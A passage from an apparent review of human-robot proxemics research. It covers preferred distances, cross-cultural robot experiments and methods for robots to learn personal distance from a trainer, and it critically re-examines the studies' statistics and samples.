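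It should make little difference to the distance whether the robot approaches the person or the person approaches the robot. Rajamohan and colleagues found that people let the robot come between 0.4 and 3.4 centimetres closer than they went themselves. They describe this difference as significant in the text but as not significant in one caption. The robot moved at about 10 centimetres per second, so an operator who reacted a third of a second late would have produced even the largest difference.

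A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is the usual way to sort lasting effects from accidents like these, but it is only as good as the data it uses. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had to get some of the information for their review and meta-analysis by email and estimate some from charts and text, as they note in the accompanying dataset, *Data for: How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*. Some questions have had little research. *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, by Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues, cites a review that found a gap in research on context, and tests the effects of room size and how much participants had to keep in mind.

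Of the effects above, those of the task and of experience with robots have the strongest evidence. The effect of the task was large at the first meeting and persisted for five weeks among the people Koay and colleagues followed, and experience shortened the distance in both experiments that examined it. Height and a human-like appearance usually increase the distance. *SensHRPS* (2025), a paper on using eye-tracking to sense whether people are comfortable near a robot, summarizes the literature in the same way, but adds that methods vary widely and that preferences depend heavily on context. Kühne and colleagues also found that people liked the most human-like robot least. The effect of gender changes direction between laboratories, so it gives no basis for setting a robot's distance.

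### Do people treat a robot like a person?

Walters and colleagues expected people to keep the distance they would keep in conversation. Most of their participants did, but 11 of the 28 walked up to within 45 centimetres, where Hall would expect only intimates. In a companion paper, *Close Encounters*, Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2005) report that fewer than a fifth of the adults wanted a robot as a friend or companion, so closeness was probably not a sign of affection. They suggest that many of these adults saw the PeopleBot as a household machine, something like a refrigerator, which would explain why some did not keep a social distance from it.

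The averages also suggest that people let robots come closer than they let strangers. In the trials by Koay and colleagues, the distance averaged 57 centimetres across the three tasks, while people in England told Sorokowska and colleagues that a stranger should stop about a metre away. But Koay's participants pressed a button as a real robot approached, while Sorokowska's marked a drawing, so the difference in method could account for much of the gap.

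A proper test compares how similar people react when a person and a robot do the same thing. Joosse and colleagues ran one in Amsterdam with 85 participants. Each stood searching a "Where's Waldo?" poster for five characters, two of whom the researchers had secretly removed so that nobody would finish. After a minute, either a robot 140 centimetres tall or a person of the participant's own sex came right up to them. Two coders rated the participants' reactions from video for negative emotion, positive emotion and physical avoidance. The combined scores were 11.3 for a person and 9.7 for a robot, on a scale from 3 to 15.

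Joosse and colleagues interpret this as leniency. People may forgive a robot that stands too close as they forgive small children or tourists, who don't know the rules yet. If so, strangers' mild reactions will mislead a robot that is learning manners from them, because a guest who excuses the robot has not accepted its distance.

There are other explanations for the stronger reactions to people. The human accomplices may have startled participants because they wore trainers, while the robot's motors were audible. The total also counts pleasant expressions and leaning towards the visitor, which were stronger towards a person too, so participants may have responded more to people in every way. An earlier paper on the same experiment reached a different conclusion, which Joosse and colleagues now call premature. They calculate that they would have needed 136 participants for a reliable answer.

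Physical avoidance, including how many steps people took and how far they moved, did not differ between the robot and the person, but a sample this small could have missed a real difference. Still, the result suggests that a robot should pay more attention to whether a bystander steps back than to his facial expression, since he may smile while backing away.

Hantula and colleagues found the opposite in their videos: participants were more comfortable when a human approached than when a robot did. Both results can be right, because a viewer who watches a robot approach may worry about whether it will stop, while someone absorbed in a poster notices it only after it has stopped. Neither experiment measured a preferred distance in centimetres, so designers cannot use them to decide how much to increase or reduce Hall's figures.

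### How much people in one room differ

The 28 adults at Hertfordshire worked or studied at the same university and met the same robot in the same room. Three were comfortable within about 15 centimetres of it, eight between 15 and 45, eleven between 45 and 120, and six only beyond 120. The 15-centimetre figure is rough because it is hardly larger than the measuring error, but the closest and farthest groups still differed by more than a metre. Changing the robot's posture, appearance or task shifts the average distance by perhaps 5 to 15 centimetres.

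If one of these people, picked at random, trained a household robot and another visited, the chance that the trainer was among the eleven who came within 45 centimetres and the visitor was not is

$$\frac{11}{28} \times \frac{17}{27} \approx 0.25$$

In about one household in four, a robot that used its trainer's distance for everybody would cross the 45-centimetre line and come closer to a visitor than the visitor had chosen to go. It is equally likely to stop farther away than the visitor chose, but the visitor can usually lean forward. The calculation assumes that people want the robot to stop where they themselves would stop. It also leaves out trainers and visitors whose distances differ within the same zone, so it understates how often the two would disagree.

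A robot could avoid some of these mistakes if it could predict a stranger's preference from something observable. To test personality as a predictor, Walters and colleagues asked participants to rate themselves on 12 traits. The standard three-part model they started with did not fit the answers, so they extracted four new factors. People who scored high on the one they called proactiveness (creative, impulsive, active) stayed farther from the robot, but the factor was derived from the same 28 people on whom it was tested. Syrdal and colleagues used a different personality test on the later group of 33 and found no overall link between personality and distance. Distance was also not linked to age, academic background or computer skills. Extraverts did let the robot come closer than introverts did when the button could stop it, but there was little difference when it couldn't.

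### What a stop does and doesn't measure

Like a mark on the survey form, a stop shows the closest acceptable distance, not the ideal one. It also gives only one point, while the route planners described earlier need a penalty for every distance. It doesn't show whether a robot 10 centimetres too close is slightly annoying or frightening.

Many experiments use questionnaires instead, often with a single question. They can ask whether the participant was comfortable, whether the robot seemed safe, whether it behaved as expected, or whether it came too near. A robot can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. In the last week of the trials by Koay and colleagues, the twelve remaining participants said which task had been most comfortable when the button did not stop the robot. Seven chose the voice commands and one chose the cups, although over the five weeks they had let the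 robot come closest with the cups. They had probably accepted the shorter distance because they needed to reach the tray.

The second experiment by Joosse and colleagues shows the same problem in questionnaire scores. A robot drove up to each of 80 participants in the Dutch town of Enschede, playing an artificial engine noise. When the noise grew and faded with the robot's speed, people found the robot more likeable and more intelligent but did not feel safer. They felt slightly safer with a robot 78 centimetres tall than with one 163 centimetres tall, but did not like it any better. A questionnaire that covered only safety or only liking would have missed one of these effects.

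Walters and colleagues measured each comfortable distance several times, which the 42-country survey did not. People who stepped back from the robot nearly always returned to within 25 centimetres of where they had first stopped. That is consistent enough to show that the large differences between people are real, but not to confirm an effect of 5 centimetres.

Asking participants whether a distance is "appropriate" comes closest to measuring a norm, because it invites them to say what a robot ought to do, but they can still answer from personal taste. Joosse and colleagues describe personal space as a social norm and treat stepping or looking away as a response to its violation, but a person who steps away could equally be acting on a preference.

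### Who takes part

Most participants in these experiments were people who happened to be near a robotics laboratory. Rajamohan and colleagues recruited students by word of mouth and paid them in snacks. The participants in Enschede were 21 years old on average. Half of the 28 adults at Hertfordshire came from departments such as computer science or electronics. Among those who met the robot in Amsterdam, 13% had built robots themselves. If people with more experience of robots want less distance from them, robots designed using samples like these will tend to come too close to everyone else.

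In *Close Encounters*, Walters and colleagues let groups of about ten schoolchildren choose where to stand around a stationary PeopleBot. The researchers excluded data from about a third of the children, some because a teacher had told them where to stand. The remaining 131 stood 1.73 metres away on average, with a standard deviation of 73 centimetres. This doesn't show that children want three times as much room as adults, because ten children can't all stand half a metre from the same robot, they could see what the others were doing, and nobody asked them to go as close as they liked.

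These experiments included few older people. Three of the 28 adults in the same paper were over 56, the oldest participant in the trials by Koay and colleagues was 50, and the oldest in Obaid and colleagues' experiment was 56. None of the papers gives separate distances for wheelchair users or autistic people. The seated participants in Obaid and colleagues' experiment sat cross-legged in front of a robot the height of a toddler. Their distances are weak evidence for someone in a wheelchair, who may be looking up at a taller robot and has to turn or reverse to move away. A designer who wants a default distance for a care home would have to guess or run a new experiment.

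### Getting used to the robot

Nearly everyone in these experiments was meeting the robot for the first time, like the friend and unlike the owner, who has had hers for a month. Koay and colleagues followed twelve of their participants through eight sessions over five weeks. The participants played games with the robot, watched television with it and opened a door for it. Their average distance from the robot was 56.5 centimetres in the first week, 57 in the second and 51.4 in the fifth. The extra distance they kept from human-looking robots also shrank.

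Koay and colleagues report that, with only twelve people, the drop in distance of about 5 centimetres fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p < 0.066). Syrdal and colleagues, describing the same trials in the same year, call it significant. *A long-term Human-Robot Proxemic study* (Walters, Oskoei and colleagues, 2011) also found that people adapt, but mostly in the first two sessions, whereas Koay and colleagues saw no change by the second week. Obaid and colleagues saw distances shrink from one trial to the next within a single visit.

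Habituation biases the owner's feedback, because she teaches the robot her preference after getting used to it, while her guests are still new to it. Going by these figures, the bias is small, and a guest is far more likely to disagree with her because people's preferences differ than because she is more used to the robot. However, results from five weeks in a laboratory house may not hold over five years at home.

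People who have got used to a robot can also want it farther away again. In the 2011 study, distances stayed fairly steady for the remaining four weeks after the first two sessions, except that some participants moved away again for short periods, apparently after the robot had malfunctioned. An owner whose robot spilled hot tea on her might well send it back to a metre and a half for a while. If the robot then kept that distance from everyone, her friend would get the distance he wanted, but only because of an accident he hadn't seen.

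## Robot experiments that compare countries

Each of those experiments took place in a single country, so a manufacturer cannot use them to decide whether a robot sold in Cairo should stop closer to people than one sold in Munich. A few researchers have directly compared people from two or three countries. If nationality strongly affected how people want a robot to approach, knowing where the visiting friend came from would help the robot choose a better default for him.

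*My Telepresence, My Culture?* (2018) studied online how people in the United States and India keep their distance when they steer a robot remotely. It describes the emerging research as fairly settled on the view that people tend to have the same cultural preferences about an approaching robot as about an approaching person. The experiments behind that view are few and small, and their results don't agree very well.

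### An online survey in three countries

*Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014) surveyed 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina about how a robot should approach a group. Participants preferred a robot that stayed out of people's intimate zone, which Hall defined as the space within 46 centimetres of a person. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than American participants did, and the Argentinians' ratings were more like the Americans'.

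Hall's scheme predicts nearly the opposite. He classed Asians and North Americans as noncontact and Latin Americans as contact, but here the Chinese participants gave what the researchers call high-contact responses and the Argentinians did not. The Argentinian result is also surprising because Argentinians let human strangers come closest in the 42-country survey by Sorokowska and colleagues.

It is less surprising given the size of the samples. Argentinians and Americans differed by only about 9 centimetres in the 42-country survey. If the 181 people were split evenly, there were about 60 per country. Suppose their answers varied within a country by 42 centimetres, the earlier estimate for strangers. The difference between two country averages would then have a standard error of

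$$42 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{60}} \approx 7.7 \text{ cm}$$

and a true difference of 9 centimetres would reach significance only about one time in five. The similarity between Argentinians and Americans is therefore weak evidence against Hall. The Chinese result is more of a problem for him, although small surveys tend to exaggerate the differences they do detect.

Because respondents judged what was appropriate towards a group, the survey also came closer to measuring a norm than a stop-distance experiment does.

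### Arab and German distances

Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*, measured distances in centimetres with 12 Arab and 12 German participants and two small Nao robots. Half of each group were women. The robots were on but did not move or speak. In one task, participants placed the second robot where it would be comfortable for a friendly conversation with the first. In the other, they placed the second robot and then stood where they would feel comfortable joining in.

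| Average distance | Arab participants | German participants |
|---|---|---|
| Robot to robot, talking to each other | 40 cm | 42 cm |
| Robot to robot, talking with the participant | 60 cm | 59 cm |
| Participant to robots | 66 cm | 86 cm |

The two groups arranged the robots in the same way and differed only in where they put themselves. Eresha and colleagues suggest that neither group saw the robots as members of its own culture. Another possibility is that 40 centimetres looks right between two robots that are only as tall as an adult's knee or thigh.

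The article reports the 20-centimetre difference as highly significant (p < 0.01), but a simple comparison using its averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.05 and a plausible range for the difference of almost zero to 40 centimetres. The two groups also overlapped a good deal. If the distances in each group follow a bell curve, the Arab participant would stand farther away than the German in roughly one in four randomly chosen Arab-German pairs.

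The direction of the difference fits Hall's classification of Arabs as a contact culture, but not the 42-country survey, in which Saudis wanted more distance from strangers than Germans did. The word "Arab" covers people from Morocco to Oman, and neither the 12 Arab participants nor the survey's Saudi sample can represent the whole region.

In their second experiment, Eresha and colleagues used mostly the same participants but had the robots approach them. Two Naos talked to each other 1.5 metres from the participant, then looked at the participant, walked over, said hello and continued talking in gibberish, so that participants wouldn't judge them by what they said. The robots stopped at 65 centimetres, the Arab distance, in one run and at 85 centimetres, the German distance, in the other. Every participant experienced both and said which they preferred.

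Half of each group preferred the Arab distance and half preferred the German one, so a robot that chose its distance by nationality would have done no better than one that chose at random. About half the participants hadn't noticed that the distance changed. The robots' gaze sometimes wandered when the face detection failed, which people found rude, and two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack them.

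The researchers then looked only at the 13 people who had noticed the distance and were not distracted. Five of the six Arabs in this subgroup preferred the Arab distance. Four of the seven Germans preferred the German distance, two preferred the Arab one, and one had no preference. Nine of the twelve people with a preference chose their own group's distance. If all twelve had chosen at random, nine or more would have done so about 7% of the time. But if six of the twelve Arabs in the whole sample preferred the Arab distance, and five of those were in the subgroup, then five of the six Arabs outside it must have preferred the German distance, a split that can easily occur by chance in a group of six.

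*Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018), a position paper, cites an experiment as preliminary support for the hypothesis that people accept a robot more readily the closer it is to their own culture. In the experiment, Dutch participants met one robot customized for German culture and another for Japanese culture. Eresha and colleagues' second experiment adds very little to that evidence.

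People who wanted the robots farther away had scored higher on a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots, which they filled in beforehand. Those who preferred 65 centimetres scored 2.75 on average and those who preferred 85 scored 3.68, while the Arab and German averages were almost identical (3.19 and 3.25). In this small sample, the questionnaire scores predicted preferred distance better than nationality did.

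### One controller in Ann Arbor and Toulouse

The *Bi3* dataset by Stratton and colleagues comes from a larger experiment with robots that moved on their own. Its 74 participants worked in pairs in Ann Arbor, Michigan, or in Toulouse. They built towers of blocks on tables around a floor 3.5 metres square while a robot drove back and forth between the tables. The experiment varied only the robot's method of predicting where people would walk and kept the cost formula described earlier the same.

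With no prediction, the robot ignored people. The static method assumed they would stay where they were, and the constant-velocity method assumed they would keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. CoHAN planned paths for the robot and the people together, assuming that both would give way. Human Scene Transformer (HST) is a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians. After each run, participants rated the robot on a nine-point scale for six words that indicate discomfort, such as "awkward" and "dangerous", and six that indicate competence.

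| Method | Discomfort, Ann Arbor | Discomfort, Toulouse | Competence, Ann Arbor | Competence, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 2.79 | 3.12 | 5.07 | 4.84 |
| Static | 2.73 | 2.42 | 5.17 | 5.22 |
| Constant velocity | 2.87 | 2.35 | 4.89 | 5.27 |
| CoHAN | 2.95 | 3.20 | 4.76 | 4.48 |
| HST | 3.00 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 5.36 |

HST did best on both measures in Toulouse and worst on both in Ann Arbor. If these results are taken at face value, a company that tested its robot only in France would choose the method that Americans liked least.

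The ratings are too uncertain for that. In Ann Arbor, the five average discomfort ratings come from 17 people and lie within 0.27 points of each other, with standard deviations above 1. In Toulouse, where 40 people answered, HST scored better than the constant-velocity method by less than a tenth of a point on each measure. HST's ratings differ more between the cities, by 0.72 points for discomfort and 0.80 for competence, but on these numbers neither difference is significant at the usual threshold (p is about 0.07 and 0.10). The 17 people may also be unrepresentative, because participants in Ann Arbor could keep their answers out of the published dataset, and half of them don't appear in it.

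In the full experiment, reported in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) analysed 80 participants, 40 from each city, and found significantly more discomfort in Ann Arbor. The robots were different in each city, so it is unclear whether the difference in discomfort has anything to do with France and America.

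Participants in Ann Arbor met a Stretch, a slim robot that weighs 25 kilograms. Those in Toulouse met a PR2, which is slightly shorter but twice as wide and weighs 227 kilograms. According to Stratton and colleagues, people in Toulouse more often gave way when the PR2 blocked a table. People in Ann Arbor tended to ignore the Stretch and reach around it, so it got stuck near the tables and stayed in their way.

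The individual ratings in the dataset fit this explanation. For HST, "awkward" and "strange" account for more than four-fifths of the gap in discomfort between the cities, while participants in Toulouse gave slightly higher ratings for "scary" and "awful". A robot stuck in front of the next block is awkward in any culture. The heavier machine may also explain why the robot that ignored people was rated relatively badly in Toulouse and quite well in Ann Arbor, since a robot that ignores people is a more serious concern when it weighs 227 kilograms.

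Although the robots ran identical software, the PR2 also stayed farther from people, moved faster and took less direct paths. The participants in Ann Arbor were also younger. Half were 22 or under, compared with one of the 40 in Toulouse.

Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that two possible causes vary together, so the data can't separate their effects. Let $C$ be the part of the difference between the cities that comes from the people and $M$ the part that comes from the machine. The experiment measures only their sum:

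$$D_1 = C + M$$

For HST's discomfort ratings, $D_1$ is 0.72. That could be all culture, all machine, or a machine effect of 1.2 partly offset by Americans being more tolerant. More participants would measure $D_1$ more precisely without dividing it up. Swapping the robots would divide it, because the difference between Ann Arbor with the PR2 and Toulouse with the Stretch would be

$$D_2 = C - M$$

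and $C$ is then half of $D_1 + D_2$. Even this assumes that people in both cities react to a robot's size in the same way, and it leaves age and everything else about the two groups inside $C$.

Stratton and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that they cannot separate the effect of culture from that of the type of robot. They consider the variety useful for training, since a model trained on two robots and two populations should perform better with a third robot or population. That is reasonable, but *Bi3* is still better as training data than as evidence about national norms. It also doesn't record which distances people preferred, because nobody could tell the robot to stop.

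### Collisions without a robot

An American delivery robot in Tel Aviv might stop because people keep walking closer to it than it was designed for, while an Israeli robot might seem pushy in Texas. Xiao, Mead and Mirsky (2023), in *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation*, use this kind of example to argue that robots need to adapt to the local culture. They set out to measure the difference by repeating an American experiment in Israel. The results that followed concern people walking into other people, and no robot took part.

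Research assistants walked through a busy campus hallway in the United States and along an enclosed campus sidewalk in Israel. When an assistant came face to face with a pedestrian, the assistant stepped left or right from about one metre away, looking either that way or the opposite way. The researchers counted a gentle bump as a full conflict and a brush or a sudden swerve as a partial one.

The article reports 145 encounters in the United States and 100 in Israel. Full conflicts occurred in about 2% of the American encounters and 38% of the Israeli ones. The figures for partial conflicts are less reliable. The article sorts the same encounters once by where the assistant looked and once by which way the assistant stepped. For Israel, one version implies about 13 partial conflicts and the other about 45. Both versions give 38 full conflicts in Israel, and the American figures also match.

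A difference between 2% and 38% is far too large to be chance, but it might come from the places or the assistants. People have less room to swerve on a crowded, enclosed path than in a wide hallway. The researchers deliberately used local assistants in each country, so if an Israeli assistant stepped aside a little later than an American one, that would have caused some of the extra bumps. Xiao and colleagues conclude that Israeli walking culture is less averse to contact. But nobody asked the Israeli pedestrians how they felt about the bumps, and they may have disliked them as much as Americans would have.

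The direction of the step comes closer to a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because keeping right only works if people expect others to do it too. In the United States, 46% of encounters led to some kind of conflict when the assistant stepped left, compared with 31% when they stepped right. In Israel, the side made little difference. The researchers call the American difference significant, although the percentages in their table give a p-value of about 0.08. If the difference is real, a robot trained among Americans would learn to pass on the right, and Israelis would have no particular reason to expect that.

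### A virtual drone in Sweden and Vietnam

The most direct recent test of whether nationality affects personal distance used the stop-distance method. In *Modeling Human-Drone Proxemics in an Augmented Reality Environment*, a master's thesis from Gothenburg, Malm and Raimer (2026) gave headsets to 37 people in Sweden and 32 in Vietnam. The headset showed a virtual drone in the real room, flying towards the participant from 21 angles, all roughly in front.

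The Swedes stopped the robot at 93 centimetres on average and the Vietnamese at 97, a difference that is not statistically significant. With samples of this size, the true Vietnamese average could be anywhere from 10 centimetres smaller than the Swedish one to 18 centimetres larger. So the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 16 centimetres, which is typical between two countries in the 42-country survey.

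It is much more informative about individuals. Malm and Raimer had up to 21 answers from each person, rather than one as in the 42-country survey, so they could measure how much of the variation lay between people (about 76%) and how much lay between one person's own trials (24%). At least within a single session, each person's preferences were fairly consistent but differed from other people's.

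One of the thesis's models used gender, culture, age and height to predict where a new person would stop the drone, and it did no better than a model without that information. In the Vietnamese group, the 23 men kept the drone about 25 centimetres farther away than the 9 women did, while Swedish men and women barely differed. This pattern was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and with only nine women in the Vietnamese group, it may be due to chance.

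The procedure could have made the two national averages more similar. Before the trials, the drone hovered one metre in front of every participant, which may have suggested the answer, and both averages ended up just below a metre. Several people said they had aimed for arm's length, though, which would give about the same figure. The researchers also removed Swedish and Vietnamese participants' stops closer than 45 centimetres when they cleaned the data, because that is the edge of Hall's intimate zone, a boundary he based on conversations among Americans.

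### Who and what stood in for a country

Malm and Raimer compared Sweden with Vietnam, and Eresha and colleagues compared Germans with Arabs, partly because of a theory that people in individualistic cultures stand farther apart than people in collectivistic ones. The usual source is the psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored whole countries for individualism. Giving a participant her country's score assumes that she is typical of it, which is a poor assumption given the earlier estimate that only about a tenth of the variation in distance lies between countries. It is also unclear how the theory applies to robots. As Eresha and colleagues describe it, people in collectivistic cultures stand close especially to members of their own group, and it isn't obvious that a robot belongs to anyone's group.

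Neither experiment included a question about what participants thought other people in their country expected. A difference between two nationalities in personal distance could therefore reflect different norms, different experience with robots, or different kinds of volunteers.

The volunteers were mostly young and often students. In the drone experiment, 45 of the 69 participants were students and 60 were under 30. All the participants in Ann Arbor were under 30, and in both cities people rated their experience with robotics at about 3.5 out of 5. Students in Gothenburg and Ho Chi Minh City may have more in common with each other than with older people in their own countries, which would hide a national difference. Recruitment can also create an apparent national difference. The Vietnamese participants found the drone more dangerous and trusted it less than the Swedes did, and Malm and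 Raimer suspect that this was because many of the Swedes were a convenience sample who already trusted the two researchers.

*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) had a better sample. It used a commercial survey panel, social media and email to reach 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan, about half of them women, with ages from 18 to over 75. It also asked whether people accept a cleaning robot that they come across in public as bystanders. It measured acceptance, so it can't show what distance people prefer. The researchers dropped 82 of the 427 valid responses, nearly one in five, because the respondents had failed an attention check. A survey like the one in China, the United States and Argentina could contain a similar share of careless answers.

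Participants often faced a poor substitute for a robot in the house. Those in the three-country survey answered questions on a screen, Eresha and colleagues' first participants arranged motionless Naos, and the drone could not have hurt anybody. None of these experiments had the same full-sized robot drive up to people in two countries until they said stop. Many laboratories around the world have a Stretch or a PR2, so two in different countries could run that experiment with the same model, then ask participants what distance they think their neighbours would find polite.

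## Trials in which a robot learns distance from its user

In a stop-distance experiment, researchers record the person's preferred distance, but the robot doesn't learn from it. The tea robot has to learn how to move from its owner's reactions. Engineers call what it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the robot's next action based on what it senses. Whether the robot keeps the same distance from a visiting friend as from its owner depends on whether the policy uses information about who is sitting in the chair.

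Since at least 2008, researchers have been building robots that learn how far to stay from people. They have thought hard about how a robot can learn this from a few short lessons, but very little about how well the learned distance suits anyone except the person who gave the lessons.

### Predicting the trainer's approval

One way to learn is to treat the trainer as a source of scores. She watches the robot and presses one button when she approves (+1) and another when she doesn't (−1). The robot uses these scores to fit a function $\hat{R}_H(s,a)$, which predicts how much she will approve of action $a$ in situation $s$. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

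$$a^* = \arg\max_a \hat{R}_H(s,a)$$

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, applied this rule to a wheeled robot called Nexi. Its policy took two inputs, the distance and angle to a prop the trainer could move, and chose between going forward, turning left, turning right and staying still. One of the five behaviours they taught it was to approach the prop and stop about two feet (61 centimetres) away, which they describe as the distance two people typically keep in conversation.

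Suppose Nexi is 90 centimetres from the prop and predicts a score of 0.7 for going forward and 0.1 for staying, so it goes forward. At 60 centimetres the predictions might be −0.5 and 0.8, so it stays. Each prediction is an average of the scores the trainer gave that action in the most similar situations so far.

People need a moment to react, so the program attributes each press to whatever Nexi was doing between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. Nexi moved at 7.5 centimetres per second, so it covered about 5 centimetres in that window. The PeopleBot in the Hertfordshire experiments drove at about a metre per second and would have covered about 60 centimetres, which is more than the distance the tea robot's owner wants to teach.

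Even at Nexi's speed, some training sessions failed, mostly because the trainer misunderstood what the robot was doing or sensing. Nexi was slow to start moving after choosing an action, so praise could be credited to the wrong action. The cameras also sometimes lost track of the prop, and the trainer kept scoring Nexi's movements while it steered by the prop's old position. Knox and colleagues responded by lengthening the actions and adding an alarm for lost tracking.

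The first author was the only trainer, and Nexi practised only with the prop, never with a person. It therefore learned one researcher's idea of a norm, without learning what a person in the prop's place would have preferred.

In an earlier paper about the same robot, *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012), Nexi did learn to keep its distance from a person, its trainer. The policy's only input was that distance, so anyone else standing in the same spot would have got the same response. The paper also proposes letting trainers react to what the robot is about to do, because a slow robot takes a long time to undo a bad move. This would be useful for teaching manners, since an owner could object before the robot came too close.

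### Choosing between two paths

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score either one. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, therefore asked raters to choose between pairs of short recordings of a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. A reward model can learn from such choices with the formula given earlier for the probability $P(A \succ B)$, known as the Bradley–Terry model. The total reward for a path is the sum of the rewards $\hat{R}(s,a)$ that the model predicts at each step. Training adjusts $\hat{R}$ to make this loss as small as possible:

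$$L = -\sum \left[\, y \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \ln P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and 0.5 if the rater had no preference. Suppose the robot in B spends five steps close to a pedestrian, the model subtracts 0.2 for each step, and the recordings are otherwise alike. A's total is higher by 1, so the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B, in which case training reduces the penalty for closeness.

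Each recording lasted about 15 seconds, and the rater gave only one answer per pair. A rater who chose A may have disliked a sudden stop in B and not noticed the distance. The model can separate such reasons only if it is trained on many pairs.

Wang and colleagues recruited ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, who made 1,500 comparisons for each of two versions of the system. For the main version, the researchers added 500 demonstrations that they recorded themselves by steering the robot with a keyboard. One reward model learned from all ten raters together.

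In simulation with five pedestrians, the robot was too close to somebody 1.8% of the time, compared with 13.7% for SARL, an earlier learning method. The comparison is unfair to SARL because the researchers counted anything within 30 centimetres as too close, while the formula used to train SARL penalized the robot only within 20 centimetres. Both limits are well inside Hall's intimate zone, so a robot could pass this test and still crowd most of the people in the surveys.

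The researchers then had ten people, with an average age of 22, walk around an open space with a real robot. Walkers who spent more than two seconds within 60 centimetres of it found the new method more comfortable than the alternatives. The others rated all three methods about equally comfortable, probably because they had seen too little of the robot to judge. Of these trials, this one came closest to testing bystanders. The paper describes recruiting raters and walkers separately, but doesn't say whether anyone was in both groups. It also doesn't compare the distances that individual raters and walkers preferred.

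### Copying a path, or inferring the reason for it

A trainer can also show the robot what to do. The robot may then simply copy her, by making this sum as small as possible:

$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

In situation $s_i$, the trainer had the robot take action $a_i$ (a driving speed and a turning rate), while the policy $\pi$ outputs $\pi(s_i)$. If she had the robot pass her at 0.20 metres per second and the policy outputs 0.25, the squared difference adds 0.0025 to the sum. Copying works well in situations close to those she demonstrated. In other situations the robot needs further training, usually reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to reach its goal without collisions.

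Instead of copying a movement, the robot can ask what costs would explain it. *Learning Robot Objectives* (2017) applies this idea to pushes. Robots traditionally treat a push as a disturbance and carry on afterwards as before, but the paper argues that a push is evidence about how the robot should be doing its task. If $\theta$ stands for the robot's objective and $u$ for the push, the general rule for such inferences is

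$$P(\theta \mid u) \propto P(u \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The right side multiplies how plausible an objective was before the push by how likely someone with that objective would be to push that way. In the earlier example, the detour became better than the direct path once the weight on personal space passed 1. If a person pushes the robot from the direct path onto the detour, weights above 1 therefore become more plausible.

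*Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Kollmitz and colleagues in which the user pushed the robot away to the distance they wanted, and the robot inferred its costs from the push. This method would also let the friend teach the tea robot, if he were willing to push it. But $\theta$ describes the robot's objective, not the wishes of whoever pushed it, so his push would also change how the robot approaches its owner unless a designer gives each person a separate $\theta$.

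### Paths drawn in virtual reality

De Heuvel and colleagues ran the most thorough trial of personalized navigation. Their 24 non-expert participants wore virtual reality headsets, drew the robot's path past them on the floor with a beam of light, and set the robot's speed with a trigger. The simulated robot immediately drove the path, which participants could keep or redraw. They drew three to five paths for each of four positions in a corridor and four in a room, which took about 20 minutes.

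The researchers then trained a separate controller for each person in each place, 48 in all, by combining the copying rule with reinforcement learning. At a second appointment, participants compared their own controllers with a standard one that only avoided obstacles and another that used fixed social costs around people. Their own controllers scored higher on comfort, closeness and overall preference (p < 0.001 for each). On a real robot, participants rated comfort at 4.5 out of 5 and how well the robot reflected their preferences at 4.3.

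Participants always saw their own controller last, which may have influenced their ratings. A bigger problem is that no participant tried somebody else's controller. On average, the paths people drew stayed at least 1.1 metres away from them, farther than either standard controller did. Participants may have liked their own controller because it suited them personally, or they may have liked any human-drawn path that left plenty of room. Swapping controllers between participants would have settled this without further training, and would have shown how a visitor fares with a robot that somebody else has taught.

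The paths varied a lot between participants. One wanted the robot to pass in a smooth curve where they could see it, while another sent it along the wall. The controllers took in the person's distance, angle and body direction but not their identity, so the second participant's robot would have followed the wall for everyone.

In a follow-up study, *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (2022), de Heuvel and colleagues gave the simulated robot a depth camera and let the user walk around. This time they recorded the demonstrations themselves, about three for each of nine scenes, and no new users judged the result.

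The researchers also switched off the robot's detection of people. In a living-room scene with someone at the couch, the robot took almost the same path as before, although it sometimes passed closer. They suggest that it had tied the behaviour to the layout of the room rather than to the person. The tea robot could likewise learn to swing wide around its owner's usual seat. It would then do so even when the seat was empty, and would not give the same room to a friend who sat somewhere else.

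De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, added settings that a user can change after training. One of them scales a penalty for being within two metres of the person:

$$r_{\text{distance}} = -10\,\frac{(d-2)^2}{(2-0.3)^2}$$

The penalty is about 3.5 at one metre and about 7.8 at half a metre. Raising its weight makes the robot keep farther away without retraining. Another setting controls how closely the robot follows a demonstrated path. The researchers, rather than a user, supplied this path, which circled the person at one metre. They also generated the comparisons for the reward model automatically, by adding random errors to the path and ranking versions with more errors lower.

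A weight that anybody can change in a moment would suit a household with guests, if somebody remembers to change it. It doesn't help when the owner and her friend are in the same room, because the researchers limited the method to one person and the policy takes only one set of weights at a time.

### Reactions people don't mean to give

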